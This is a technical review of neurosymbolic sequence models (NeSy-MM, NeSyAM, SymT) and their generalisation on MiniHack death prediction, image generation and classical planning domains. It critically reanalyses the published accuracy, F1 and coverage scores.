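Small details of the program determine whether monsters are treated as independent. In the example program, all monsters share a single clumsiness fact, so either all of them are clumsy or none is. If two monsters are each close with probability 0.6, the probability that at least one of them hits is 0.25 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.21. If clumsiness were instead sampled separately for each monster, the probability would be 1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28. With one monster both programs give 0.15, so training games with a single monster cannot show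 which program is right.

The model assumes that all enemies behave alike, so the program uses the same network for each one. The model's predictions would go wrong if enemies got in each other's way, which cannot happen in games with one enemy.

The transformer baseline predicts death directly from the input, so it has no separate enemy model that a program could apply twice. The NeSy-MM outscored it on balanced accuracy in six of the seven settings outside the training range.

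### Generating images of the game

De Smet and colleagues also tested the model on an in-distribution task, in which the test rooms are the same size as the training rooms. An agent starts on a random square of an empty MiniHack room and moves up, down, left or right at random. During training, the models receive sequences of images with the actions taken, and learn to reconstruct the images. At test time, they receive a list of actions and must generate images of an agent following it.

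The NeSy-MM is given the movement rule and has to learn what the room and the agent look like. The Deep-HMM and the third model, a variational transformer, have to learn the movement rule as well as these appearances. The variational transformer encodes images as probability distributions over hidden vectors and uses a transformer to update them from one step to the next.

There are two scores. Path accuracy measures how closely the agent's path in the generated images matches the true path, using a separately trained classifier to locate the agent. Pixel error is the average difference in pixel values.

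| Grid | Model | Path accuracy | Pixel error × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | NeSy-MM | 97.2% | 3.32 |
| 5 by 5 | Variational transformer | 91.4% | 3.30 |
| 5 by 5 | Deep-HMM | 44.6% | 4.97 |
| 10 by 10 | NeSy-MM | 89.6% | 3.78 |
| 10 by 10 | Variational transformer | 30.6% | 2.23 |
| 10 by 10 | Deep-HMM | 1.5% | 4.66 |

On the larger grid, the transformer has the lowest pixel error but still gets most of the path wrong. The agent fills only one square in a hundred, so an image with the agent in the wrong place scores nearly as well as a correct one. De Smet and colleagues, writing for a general audience, describe the transformer's images as mostly crisp but completely wrong about the movement. The Deep-HMM's images show several overlapping ghost images of the agent moving erratically around the room. The Deep-HMM's score of 1.5% is close to the 1% that guessing among 100 squares would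 score, if the measure counts single images.

The movement rule is exact, so the 10% or so that the NeSy-MM loses must come from elsewhere. The networks may have misjudged the agent's starting position, in which case the rule produces a consistent path in the wrong place. They may also have drawn the agent in the wrong square, and the scoring classifier can make mistakes too.

These results show that a model with the movement rule needs to learn less from the images than a model without it, and that this advantage grows with the size of the grid. I think they are only weak evidence about generalisation. The transformer got 91.4% on the small grid, so it could largely learn the movement there, and more training data might have helped it on the large one.

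### Changing the rules after training

The movement rule is program text, so users can add to it after training. De Smet and colleagues asked the trained image model for the moves right, down, left, up, right, right, up, right, and forbade the agent from entering the area to the right of its starting position. The first, sixth and eighth moves would have taken it there. In the generated images, the agent stayed in place for those moves and carried out the others. According to De Smet and colleagues, the other models would need retraining on data that includes the new restriction.

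Changing the program after training goes back to VAEL, a system by Misino and colleagues that combines a logic program with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and draws new images from them. After training on pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sums, VAEL could generate pairs for multiplication or subtraction once its users swapped the program. In both systems, someone must write the rule for the new behaviour using symbols the model already has.

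VAEL also shows why it helps to split the problem into steps. Its grid task used images of two consecutive states on a 3 by 3 grid. When De Smet and colleagues gave it a single sequence of length 10 on the same size of grid, it had not finished after 6 hours. They attribute this to treating the whole sequence as one joint problem. Ten positions with nine options each give about 3.5 billion combinations before the program rules out illegal moves. A NeSy-MM considers one transition at a time, and a training step on a batch of sequences took 0.25 seconds on both the 5 by 5 and the 10 by 10 grid.

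### Costs and later work

Someone has to choose the symbols for a NeSy-MM and write correct rules for them. The amount of computation in the exact step depends on how well the state splits into clusters, and in the worst case it still grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster.

Related methods also need a lot of computation for long sequences. Some neurosymbolic models turn a rule about a sequence into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, and update the probability of each state at every step. *Time to Reason* (2026) compares several ways of training networks with such rules. Its experiments on sequence length limited every method to 30 passes through the training data because the automaton-based methods were too slow for more.

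*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning With Sequential Guarantees*, by De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, who also developed the NeSy-MM, proposes using the model to control an agent. It builds on an existing method that blocks actions which are unsafe at the next step. Looking only one step ahead can be insufficient. In the paper's example, an agent must lure two monsters away from a staircase before going there, and the plan's safety can't be judged from any single step. The proposed agent would choose actions on the condition that it stays safe up to some later time T. The paper contains no experiments, and the guarantee would depend on how accurately the model predicts the monsters' behaviour.

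A follow-up paper, *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026), presents NeSyAM, a NeSy-MM that learns the STRIPS actions themselves. Its designers supply the names of the possible facts and actions. The training data consist of images, the actions taken and a full description of the final state. For each pair of an action and a fact, the model learns four probabilities: that the action adds the fact ($p_A$), deletes it ($p_D$), requires it and leaves it true ($p_P$), or has nothing to do with it ($p_N$).

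The logic of STRIPS then limits which roles are possible. An action can't require or delete a fact that is currently false, so for such a fact only two roles remain:

$$p(\text{true next} \mid \text{false now}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_N}.$$

If the model gives "adds" a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three roles 0.1, a false fact becomes true with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The designers define the four roles, and the model learns which one applies.

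Kikaj and colleagues compared NeSyAM with ROSAME-I, an earlier system that interprets each image separately, on six planning domains. The domains contain 191 action-fact pairs, of which 90 are relevant, meaning that the action adds, deletes or requires the fact. With complete images, NeSyAM recovered all 90 relevant roles and ROSAME-I recovered 87 on average. When they hid random parts of the images, NeSyAM averaged 88.3 and ROSAME-I 61.3. NeSyAM can use earlier and later steps to fill in what an image doesn't show. But it is much worse than ROSAME-I at recognising when a fact has nothing to do with an action. Over all 191 pairs, with complete images, NeSyAM got 118.3 right and ROSAME-I 183.3.

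In Blocksworld, they also raised the number of blocks from five to eight. NeSyAM found all 18 relevant roles at every size, while ROSAME-I fell from 18 to 7.7. They trained at each size separately, so this measures how well learning scales, not whether actions learned with five blocks work with eight. NeSyAM's training time rose from 1,888 to 3,353 seconds, while ROSAME-I's rose from 1,474 to 1,857. Some of NeSyAM's training time may be avoidable. In a five-block test with parts of the images hidden, two sampled histories per training example worked as well as 256 and took 1,180 seconds instead of 2,951.

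## Predicting deaths in NetHack rooms with more enemies and larger grids

De Smet and colleagues tested whether the NeSy-MM also works outside its training range by adding enemies to the MiniHack room and having three models predict whether the agent would die. They trained the models on one version of the game and tested them on seven others.

### The task and who knows what

The agent starts on some square and carries out a list of moves while the enemies try to kill it. The models get symbolic inputs instead of images: the coordinates of the starting square, the list of actions, and whether an enemy hit the agent at each step. The label is 1 if the agent dies during the game and 0 if it survives. The inputs don't include the enemies' positions, so two games with the same start and the same moves can end differently, and even a perfect model of the game would get some of them wrong.

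De Smet and colleagues trained on 10-move games with one enemy on a 10 by 10 grid, and tested on all eight combinations of grid width, game length and number of enemies. They ran the experiment five times and reported averages with standard errors.

The three models start with very different amounts of knowledge:

| Knowledge | NeSy-MM | Deep-HMM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an action moves the agent | given | learned | learned |
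| How hits and damage lead to death | given | learned | learned |
| How enemies move | learned | learned | learned, if at all |
| The game as a chain of states, each depending only on the last | given | given | not given |

The transformer may never form anything like a model of an enemy, because it only has to output the label.

### The scores

The main results are in balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%:

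| Grid | Moves | Enemies | Games ending in death | Transformer | Deep-HMM | NeSy-MM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 (training) | 10 | 1 | 17.2% | 75.7 ± 1.4 | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 1.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 2 | 60.9% | 68.6 ± 0.8 | 38.4 ± 0.2 | 78.1 ± 0.7 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 1 | 89.0% | 50.4 ± 0.2 | 50.0 ± 0.4 | 67.7 ± 0.9 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 2 | 99.0% | 16.1 ± 1.3 | 49.3 ± 0.2 | 57.5 ± 0.6 |
| 15 × 15 | 10 | 1 | 9.9% | 78.5 ± 3.1 | cannot run | 57.2 ± 1.8 |
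| 15 × 15 | 10 | 2 | 32.1% | 67.9 ± 1.8 | cannot run | 75.6 ± 0.4 |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 1 | 75.1% | 50.5 ± 0.2 | cannot run | 71.9 ± 0.6 |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 2 | 96.7% | 41.5 ± 2.4 | cannot run | 77.1 ± 2.1 |

In the training setting, the transformer scores 11 points higher than the NeSy-MM. The NeSy-MM scores almost 10 points higher with a second enemy, 17 points higher with twice as many moves, and nearly 36 points higher when both changes are combined with a larger grid. But when only the grid grows, the transformer scores 21 points higher, and slightly better than it did in the training setting. On the model's project page, De Smet and colleagues claim that the NeSy-MM generalises to larger grids "unlike transformer baselines". The table supports this only when the number of moves or enemies also increases.

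The transformer scores between 67% and 79% in all four settings with 10 moves, and never above 51% in the four with 20. De Smet and colleagues suggest that it keeps a good score only where the share of deaths stays close to the 17.2% in the training games. That fits the larger grid, where 9.9% of games end in death, but it doesn't fit the other settings very well. The transformer scores about the same with 32.1% deaths (67.9%) as with 60.9% (68.6%), then drops to chance at 75.1%, the lowest share of deaths in any setting with 20 moves. Game length looks like the better explanation, possibly because the weights that handle moves 11 to 20 were never trained, as happens with learned position vectors, but the scores alone can't confirm this mechanism.

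The NeSy-MM scores higher in five of the seven shifted settings than in the one it trained on. It can hardly have learned more about games with two enemies than about games with one, so some of the shifted tests must be easier for it. Judging robustness from a single column is therefore risky. When a second enemy is added, the transformer's score drops by 7 points and the NeSy-MM's rises by 14, but both figures combine changes in the model's competence and in the test's difficulty. Comparing the models within a row avoids this problem.

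### F1 against a program that always answers "dies"

De Smet and colleagues also report F1, and find that it paints a similar picture. It does rank the NeSy-MM above the transformer in the same six shifted settings. But deaths are very common in several of them, so the table includes the F1 of a program that always answers "dies":

| Setting | Always "dies" | Transformer | Deep-HMM | NeSy-MM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
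| 10 × 10, 10 moves, 1 enemy (training) | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 10 × 10, 10 moves, 2 enemies | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 10 × 10, 20 moves, 1 enemy | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 10 × 10, 20 moves, 2 enemies | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 15 × 15, 10 moves, 1 enemy | 0.18 | 0.57 | – | 0.15 |
| 15 × 15, 10 moves, 2 enemies | 0.49 | 0.52 | – | 0.65 |
| 15 × 15, 20 moves, 1 enemy | 0.86 | 0.02 | – | 0.78 |
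| 15 × 15, 20 moves, 2 enemies | 0.98 | 0.02 | – | 0.98 |

In five of the seven shifted settings, the NeSy-MM's F1 is no higher than the constant answer's. It is clearly higher only with two enemies and 10 moves, on either grid. The F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are therefore no evidence that the model can predict which of those games end in death, and the case for its robustness has to rest on balanced accuracy.

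The two scores are more useful together. Let p be the share of deaths, B the balanced accuracy (as a fraction) and F the F1 score. They determine r, the share of deaths that a model catches, and s, the share of survivals that it recognises:

$$r = \frac{F\,[\,p + (1-p)(1-2B)\,]}{2p - F}, \qquad s = 2B - r.$$

For the transformer with a second enemy, p is 0.609, B is 0.686 and F is 0.59, which gives r = 0.44 and s = 0.94. These are reconstructions from rounded averages, so they are only approximate. In some rows the denominator is too close to zero for the result to mean much. Three of the shifted settings give reasonably stable values:

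| Setting | Transformer: deaths caught | Transformer: survivals recognised | NeSy-MM: deaths caught | NeSy-MM: survivals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, 10 moves, 2 enemies | 44% | 94% | 72% | 84% |
| 10 × 10, 20 moves, 1 enemy | 1% | 100% | 91% | 44% |
| 15 × 15, 20 moves, 1 enemy | 1% | 100% | 69% | 74% |

In 20-move games, the transformer almost always predicts survival, although most of the agents die. Its F1 of 0.02 in all four of these settings means that it identifies about 1% of deaths. The NeSy-MM predicts death more often as the game becomes more dangerous. On the small grid with 20 moves, it misses about 9% of deaths but identifies 44% of survivals. Compared with always predicting death, this raises balanced accuracy to 18 points above chance but lowers F1.

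Two pairs of published scores are inconsistent. With 17.2% deaths, the Deep-HMM's balanced accuracy of 59.9% in the training setting implies an F1 of at least 0.33, whatever mixture of errors it made, but the reported F1 is 0.25. The NeSy-MM's balanced accuracy of 57.2% on the larger grid implies an F1 of at least 0.20, but the reported F1 is 0.15. Averaging over runs that differ a lot could explain some of the second mismatch but hardly any of the first, because the Deep-HMM's runs barely differ. The test games may have had a slightly different death rate from the published one, or the scores may come from averaging over small batches of games. The mismatches don't change which model leads, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between scores.

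### When almost nobody survives

With 20 moves and two enemies on the small grid, half of the balanced accuracy depends on the 1% of agents that survive. The NeSy-MM scores 57.5% here, which corresponds to recognising about one survivor in six. If all five runs used the same test games, the standard error of 0.6 measures only how much the trained models differ and leaves out the uncertainty from testing on so few survivors.

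The transformer's 16.1% in this setting is stranger, and De Smet and colleagues don't explain it. A model that always predicts "lives" has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the F1 of 0.02 implies that the transformer predicts "lives" for about 99% of the agents that die. To score 16.1%, it would also have to predict "dies" for more than two-thirds of the few agents that survive, which means it would be distinguishing the two groups but mislabelling most of both.

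The scores may instead result from how the evaluation program averaged them. It may have calculated balanced accuracy on small batches of games, counted a missing class as zero, and then averaged over the batches. A model that always answers "lives" would then score 50% on a batch with at least one survivor and 0% on a batch with none. With batches of 40 games, its average would be about 17% where 1% of the agents survive, about 37% where 3.3% survive, and almost 50% in the other two 20-move settings. The reported scores are 16.1%, 41.5%, 50.4% and 50.5%.

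This is a guess from the pattern of the numbers, but readers can check it because De Smet and colleagues have made their code public. If it is right, the transformer's real score with all three shifts is about 50%, which is chance level rather than below it. The same averaging would have lowered the NeSy-MM's score in that row, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 36 points. Either way, the transformer fails with all three shifts because it misses nearly every death.

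### The larger grid on its own

The NeSy-MM's 57.2% on the larger grid is a problem for the idea that relational rules transfer, because its design should have made this one of the easier shifts. De Smet and colleagues comment on the transformer's good score in this row but not on their own model's poor one, so what follows is inference.

The NeSy-MM scores 75.6% on the 15 by 15 grid with two enemies and 71.9% with 20 moves. These scores are evidence against one possible explanation, that the enemy network moves enemies badly when they are farther from the agent than in any training game. Enemies can be that far away on this grid, so a network with this problem should have done badly in those games too.

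The cut-off for answering "dies" may matter more. A probabilistic model outputs a probability of death, and usually the answer is "dies" when that probability exceeds one half. Suppose a fifth of the games are risky, with a 40% chance of death, and the rest are fairly safe, with a 2.5% chance. Overall, 10% of the agents die, about as many as on the larger grid. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities always answers "lives", because none exceeds one half, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. With a cut-off of 20%, the same model would correctly predict 80% of the deaths and 87% of the survivals, for a balanced accuracy of 83%. A model with good probabilities can therefore score poorly at a fixed cut-off.

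This account predicts weak scores where one outcome is rare, and the NeSy-MM's two lowest scores are in the settings with 9.9% and 99.0% deaths. It fits less well with the score of 77.1% in the setting with 96.7% deaths, and it doesn't explain the transformer's 78.5% on the larger grid. Apparently the transformer learned to separate dangerous games from safe ones more sharply, as its lead in the training setting also suggests, and kept that ability when only the grid size changed. De Smet and colleagues don't report a score that is independent of a cut-off, such as the probability that a model ranks a random fatal game above a random survived one, which would help to settle this.

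### What the Deep-HMM comparison isolates

The Deep-HMM, which keeps the NeSy-MM's probabilistic structure but not its rules, scores 38.4%, 50.0% and 49.3% in the three shifted settings it can run. By the formula above, with 20 moves and one enemy it catches about 71% of deaths and recognises about 29% of survivals. It therefore predicts death about 71% of the time whether or not the agent dies, so its predictions give no information about the outcome. Probabilistic structure alone did not make the model robust in these settings.

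The NeSy-MM, which is given the rules, beats the Deep-HMM by only about 5 points in the training setting (64.5% to 59.9%), but by 40 points with a second enemy. This is the experiment's best evidence that supplied rules matter most outside the training range, although the two models also encode positions differently, which may account for part of the gap.

However, the Deep-HMM had not learned the training task well. At 59.9%, it was 16 points behind the transformer, so it had little skill to lose when the game changed. It had to learn how actions move the agent from a record of hits alone, which is very indirect evidence. Its result may therefore reflect the difficulty of learning from hits more than the value of probabilistic structure. A chain of hidden states might still help a network that has learned the one-enemy game properly.

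### Structure or supplied knowledge

De Smet and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the transformer, which is the harder one to interpret. In their article for a general audience, they explain that the models read symbolic game states instead of images so that all of them have the same precise information. The models do receive the same data, but they don't start with the same knowledge of the rules. The designers wrote the rules of movement and damage into one model, while the transformer had to learn them from 10-move games with one enemy.

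The death rates give an idea of how much these rules are worth. In training games 17.2% of the agents die. If a second enemy were simply a second, independent chance of dying, the rate with two enemies would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.172)^2 \approx 31\%.$$

The actual rate is 60.9%. On the larger grid, the same calculation gives 19%, but the actual rate is 32.1%. This is probably because damage adds up, so two enemies together can kill an agent that would have survived either one alone. Within 20 moves, 89.0% of the agents die, compared with the 31% expected if each stretch of ten moves carried the same risk. Enemies need time to reach the agent, and damage from early hits carries over into later moves.

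A model that has learned only how risky a short game with one enemy is would therefore greatly underestimate the risk in the other games, even if it extrapolated sensibly. It has to account for the agent's limited health and for how hits from any enemy, at any time, reduce it. The NeSy-MM's designers supplied these damage rules, while the transformer had to infer them from games that were usually too short for the agent to die.

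According to the same article, symbolic methods can learn a general rule, such as that no agent may hit a box of explosives, from data with only a few agents and boxes. The NetHack experiment doesn't test this ability, because its logical rules came from people who know the game. The model learned only how the enemies move, and it used a neural network for that.

The NeSy-MM's lead with more enemies and longer games could come from its relational structure, from the facts about damage and movement, or from both. Comparing it with the Deep-HMM can't show which, because the Deep-HMM lacks both the structure and the facts.

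### The missing baselines

Testing several other models would make the result easier to interpret. The simplest is a transformer that receives the agent's square at every step, which a small program can calculate from the starting square and the actions. The transformer would then have the results of the movement rule without any logic inside the network. The program could also supply a running total of the hits. If this transformer matched the NeSy-MM in 20-move games, supplied knowledge would explain the NeSy-MM's lead there. If it still predicted "lives" for every game, the more likely explanation would be the way transformers handle length.

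Varied training data would be another way to supply some of the knowledge. The transformer could train on games of 5 to 12 moves before the test on games of 20 moves, and every model could train on rooms with one or two enemies before a test on rooms with three.

The comparison also lacks a recurrent network, which could show whether the collapse at 20 moves is specific to the transformer. If the record of hits is available at test time as well as in training, a very simple baseline would be a program that counts the hits and answers "dies" above some number chosen on the training games. It might do well because damage adds up.

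The most direct test would replace one rule at a time in the NeSy-MM with a neural network that still works with relative positions and treats every enemy alike. If the score with two enemies dropped when the damage rule was replaced but not when the movement rule was, the advantage would come from the particular fact about NetHack that the damage rule encodes. If the score dropped in neither case, the advantage would come from the relational form.

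## Generating plans for more objects in four classical domains

The NetHack models only had to predict whether an agent would die. A model that writes a whole plan is much less likely to succeed by luck. Fritzsche and colleagues built test problems for plan-writing models in four standard domains, and Gupta and colleagues reused them to test a different kind of model. Their results let us compare three designs: PlanGPT, a transformer that ignores object names, and a model that predicts the next state.

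The four domains are Blocksworld, Gripper, Visitall and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within a city and airplanes carry them between airports in different cities.

| Domain | Size measured in | Training problems | Training sizes | Larger test sizes | Larger test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | blocks | 9 | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 |
| Gripper | balls | 4 | 2–8 | 12–42 | 16 |
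| Visitall | cells | 207 | 1–16 | 24–121 | 219 |
| Logistics | goals | 12 | 1–5 | 7–15 | 18 |

There are few training problems, but they are small enough for a program to list every state that can occur in them. Fritzsche and colleagues drew their training examples from all these states, pairing each with a shortest plan to the goal. Gupta and colleagues used only the plans for the original problems, so their models had far less data. The interpolation sets are small, with only three problems each in Blocksworld and Gripper, where solving one more or one fewer changes a run's score by a third. All scores below are coverage, averaged over three training runs.

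### PlanGPT's four weaknesses

The first weakness that Fritzsche and colleagues find in PlanGPT concerns object names. PlanGPT's training program gives most objects random names from a fixed vocabulary, so that the network doesn't attach a meaning to any one name. With n objects and v available names, the number of ways to name the same problem is

$$\frac{v!}{(v-n)!}.$$

Eight objects can be assigned eight names in 40,320 ways, and the number grows quickly when the vocabulary needs enough names for larger problems. The main experiments use 123 names because the largest test problem has 121 objects. A problem with seven blocks then has about 360 trillion possible namings, and PlanGPT is trained on only a small sample of them.

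The second weakness is that the original names in Visitall reveal cell coordinates. Fritzsche and colleagues prevented this leak in this comparison by randomising all names.

The third weakness comes from the order in which the facts are written. A state with ten facts and a goal with three can be written in 10! × 3!, or about 22 million, orders. PlanGPT sorts the facts first, which removes most of this variation. But a larger problem has a longer list, so the same kind of fact can appear at a position where it never appeared in training. The fourth weakness is that long strings use position vectors that PlanGPT has not trained.

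On the larger problems, PlanGPT scored 0 in Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics, and at most 0.02 in Visitall. It had also learned little at familiar sizes, where its interpolation scores without outside help were 0.56 in Blocksworld, 0 in Gripper, 0.05 in Visitall and 0.07 in Logistics. PlanGPT's original training used 63,000 problems per domain, far more than the 4 to 207 here, so these scores don't show how it would extrapolate after that training.

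Gupta and colleagues also tested Plansformer, an older planner made by training CodeT5, a language model for code, on plans. They used the published version without retraining it. It solved every Blocksworld problem with five or eight blocks but only 2 of the 20 larger ones. It scored zero in the other three domains, but its developers had not trained it on them, so those scores don't measure the effect of problem size.

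### A transformer that treats renamed problems alike

Fritzsche and colleagues designed the Symmetry-Aware Transformer (SymT) to address these weaknesses. Its encoder reads the state and the goal and turns each fact into a single vector. For on(a, b), it joins the vectors for "on", a and b end to end and passes the result through one linear layer. The vector for a comes before the vector for b, so on(a, b) stays different from on(b, a). Goal facts get their own predicates, such as goal_on. The encoder uses no position numbers, so the order of the facts can't affect its output.

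The decoder, which writes the plan, has no position vectors either. It can still be sensitive to the order of the actions, because each new word can draw only on the words before it. A long plan no longer needs position vectors that were never trained, but it can still have more steps than any training plan.

For the names, Fritzsche and colleagues changed the training instead of the architecture. A program makes two copies of each training problem with different names and runs the network on both. The loss then has three terms:

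$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{att}} + L_{\text{hid}}.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The second term is the squared difference between the attention weights in the two copies. If the network connects a fact about block3 with a goal about block3 in one copy, it should connect the same fact and goal in the other copy, where the block may be called block71. The third term compares only 32 of the 768 numbers in the internal vectors, so the rest of each vector can still hold the object's name, which the decoder needs to write the plan.

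Fritzsche and colleagues trained two versions, both smaller than PlanGPT, which has 117 million parameters. The first has 16 million parameters and generates plans. The second has 7 million and estimates how many actions remain before the goal. To get a plan from the second, a program tries every legal action at each step and takes the one that leads to the lowest estimate.

### How much help comes from the decoding program

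Fritzsche and colleagues used three strategies to get plans from the networks that write them, and each gives the network a different amount of symbolic help:

- In **greedy decoding**, the program always takes the most probable next word. The network gets no help with the rules.
- With an **applicability filter**, the program follows the plan with the true STRIPS actions and blocks words that would lead to an illegal action. After "move roomA", for example, it allows only rooms that the robot can reach from room A. It also stops when the goal holds.
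- **Regrounding** adds to the filter. After each action, the program calculates the new state and gives it to the network as the start of a fresh problem, so the network only ever has to choose a first action.

On the larger problems, the scores were as follows:

| Domain | PlanGPT, best strategy | SymT, greedy | SymT, filter | SymT, regrounding | SymT, distance estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
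| Blocksworld | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gripper | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Visitall | 0.02 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Logistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With greedy decoding, SymT solves almost none of the larger problems. Most of its success depends on a program that uses the transition function. That program isn't sufficient on its own, since PlanGPT used it too and still solved almost nothing.

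Regrounding makes the largest difference in Gripper. The program tracks which balls have been moved over a long plan, so the network no longer has to. SymT can therefore handle more balls than in training, but this is not evidence that the network can track them by itself.

In Blocksworld, regrounding has the opposite effect. SymT scores 0 with it even on eight blocks, where greedy decoding solves every problem. Fritzsche and colleagues don't explain this, but loops are a possible cause. Under regrounding the choice of action depends only on the current state, so if a state recurs, the program repeats the same actions until it reaches the token limit. This would happen if the network picked up a block and put it straight back. A network that can read its own earlier actions has some information it could use to break the loop.

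An ablation tested how much the comparison of renamed copies contributes by removing it. This changed the plan writer's best score on larger problems from 0.13 to 0.15 in Blocksworld, from 0.79 to 0.85 in Gripper and from 0.64 to 0.47 in Visitall. The first two differences are well within the variation between runs, and the drop in Visitall is uncertain with only three runs. Adding the comparison to PlanGPT raised its best score to only 0.04. Most of the plan writer's advantage over PlanGPT must therefore come from the rest of its design, though no experiment separates the effect of omitting position vectors from that of encoding each fact as one vector.

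The comparison matters more for the version that estimates distances. Without the comparison, that version's score in Visitall falls from 0.42 to 0.04. Fritzsche and colleagues suggest this is because the distance to the goal depends on every object, whereas the next action often depends on only a few. The extra loss terms also made training more stable. Across all their experiments, 19 models broke down during training without the terms, and one did with them.

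### Turning a state into counts

Gupta and colleagues describe a state without names, using Weisfeiler-Leman colouring, a method from 1968 for comparing graphs. For example, suppose the hand holds block a, and blocks b and c stand on the table with nothing on top of them. The goal is on(a, b).

A program first builds a graph with a node for each block, each true fact and each goal. Here the graph has nine nodes: the three blocks, holding(a), clear(b), clear(c), ontable(b), ontable(c) and the unreached goal on(a, b). The program links each fact or goal to the blocks in it and labels each link with the block's position, so on(a, b) has a link labelled 1 to a and a link labelled 2 to b.

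Each node starts with a colour that gives its type. All three blocks have the colour "object", clear(b) has the same colour as clear(c), and ontable(b) the same as ontable(c). That makes five colours. In each round, every node then gets a new colour, which depends on its old colour and on the colours and link labels of its neighbours:

1. In round 1, the blocks become different from each other. Block a has a "holding" fact and the first place in an unreached goal. Block b has a "clear" fact, an "ontable" fact and the second place in that goal, and block c has only the "clear" and "ontable" facts. The facts clear(b) and clear(c) still match, because at the start of the round each had a plain "object" as its only neighbour. There are now seven colours.
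2. In round 2, clear(b) and clear(c) separate as well, because their blocks now have different colours. The same happens to the two "ontable" facts, and all nine nodes have different colours.

Gupta and colleagues stop after two rounds. The program then counts how many nodes had each colour over all the rounds, and this list of counts is the input to the model. The list has one entry for each colour that occurred in training, so its length is the same for 7 blocks as for 17. In Blocksworld it has 172 entries. (Another table in the extended paper gives 587, but the reported size of the network fits only 172.)

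### Choosing the nearest legal successor

The model reads the counts φ(s) for the current state and φ(g) for the goal. In one version it predicts the next state's counts directly. In the other it predicts the change and adds this to the current counts:

$$\hat{\varphi}(s_{t+1}) = \varphi(s_t) + f_\theta(\varphi(s_t), \varphi(g)).$$

In the example, three actions are legal. The table gives the counts of the starting colours for the current state and for each possible successor, leaving out the later rounds:

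| Colour | Now | After stack(a, b) | After stack(a, c) | After put-down(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| handempty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| clear | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ontable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| on, a goal already reached | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on, a goal not yet reached | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on, not a goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the model predicts a change of −0.9 for "holding", +0.8 for "handempty", +0.7 for reached goals, −0.6 for unreached goals and 0 for the rest. No real action produces exactly these changes, so the program chooses the action whose true changes are closest to the prediction. Here that is stack(a, b), at a distance of 0.55, compared with 1.38 for stack(a, c) and 1.70 for put-down(a). The program then calculates the real next state from the STRIPS actions, and the model starts from that state at the next step, so errors in the predicted counts don't accumulate.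 Gupta and colleagues also keep the three best partial plans at each step, which adds a little search.

They tested two learners. One is an LSTM, which keeps a summary of the earlier states. The other, XGBoost, is a collection of decision trees that uses only the current state and the goal. Their scores on the larger problems were:

| Domain | SymT, best | LSTM, next state | LSTM, change | Trees, next state | Trees, change |
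|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gripper | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Visitall | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Logistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In one passage Gupta and colleagues give the two LSTM scores in Gripper as 0.25 and 0.17. Their results table has 0.42 and 0.25, and they use 0.42 elsewhere.)

The trees that predict changes solve half of the larger Blocksworld problems and every larger Visitall problem, but no Gripper problems, even at sizes within the training range. A user would have to know in advance which learner suits the domain. The LSTM also varies a lot between runs: in Gripper it averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

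Predicting the change helps the trees in both domains where they work at all. Gupta and colleagues point out that a STRIPS action alters only a few facts, so most of the change is zero. Predicting the change may also help because a decision tree's outputs can't go far beyond the values in its training data. That is a problem for predicting counts that grow with the number of blocks, but the change from one action stays small however many blocks there are.

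### What the graph features do and don't extend

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the graph description matters by replacing it with fixed slots. In their Blocksworld encoding, each block's number is 0 if it is on the table, −1 if the hand holds it, and j if it is on block j. The state in the example becomes 0, −1, 0, 0, followed by −99 for every empty slot. The first 0 is an unused slot. There are enough slots for the largest test problem, but the later ones contain only −99 in training, so the models learn nothing about blocks in those slots.

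With fixed slots, the same learners scored between 0 and 0.16 on larger problems. The 0.16 was in Visitall, where the trees solved 95% of the interpolation problems with this encoding, so the drop is clearly due to size. In Blocksworld, the fixed-slot models scored at most 0.11 with five blocks. Their score of 0 on larger problems is weaker evidence about extrapolation because they had not learned the domain.

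A larger problem can produce unfamiliar colours even though the counts from the graph have a fixed length. In Blocksworld, a block has only a few facts attached to it however many blocks there are, and in Visitall a cell has at most four neighbours. But in Gripper, every ball in room A adds a link to the node for room A, so a room with 20 balls has a different colour from a room with 8. The colour for 20 balls has no entry in the list, so the program ignores it. In round 2, the facts about those balls also get new colours.

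Odd numbers of balls cause the same trouble. Room B has one goal fact per ball, and the training problems have 2, 4, 6 or 8 balls, so a problem with 5 balls gives room B a colour that never occurred in training. This would explain why the trees fail in Gripper even on 3, 5 and 7 balls, although Gupta and colleagues don't test this explanation. They conclude that Gripper needs a memory of earlier steps. Both explanations may be right, because the best Gripper plan repeats six actions (two pick-ups, a move, two drops and a move back), and an LSTM could learn this cycle without using the room's colour.

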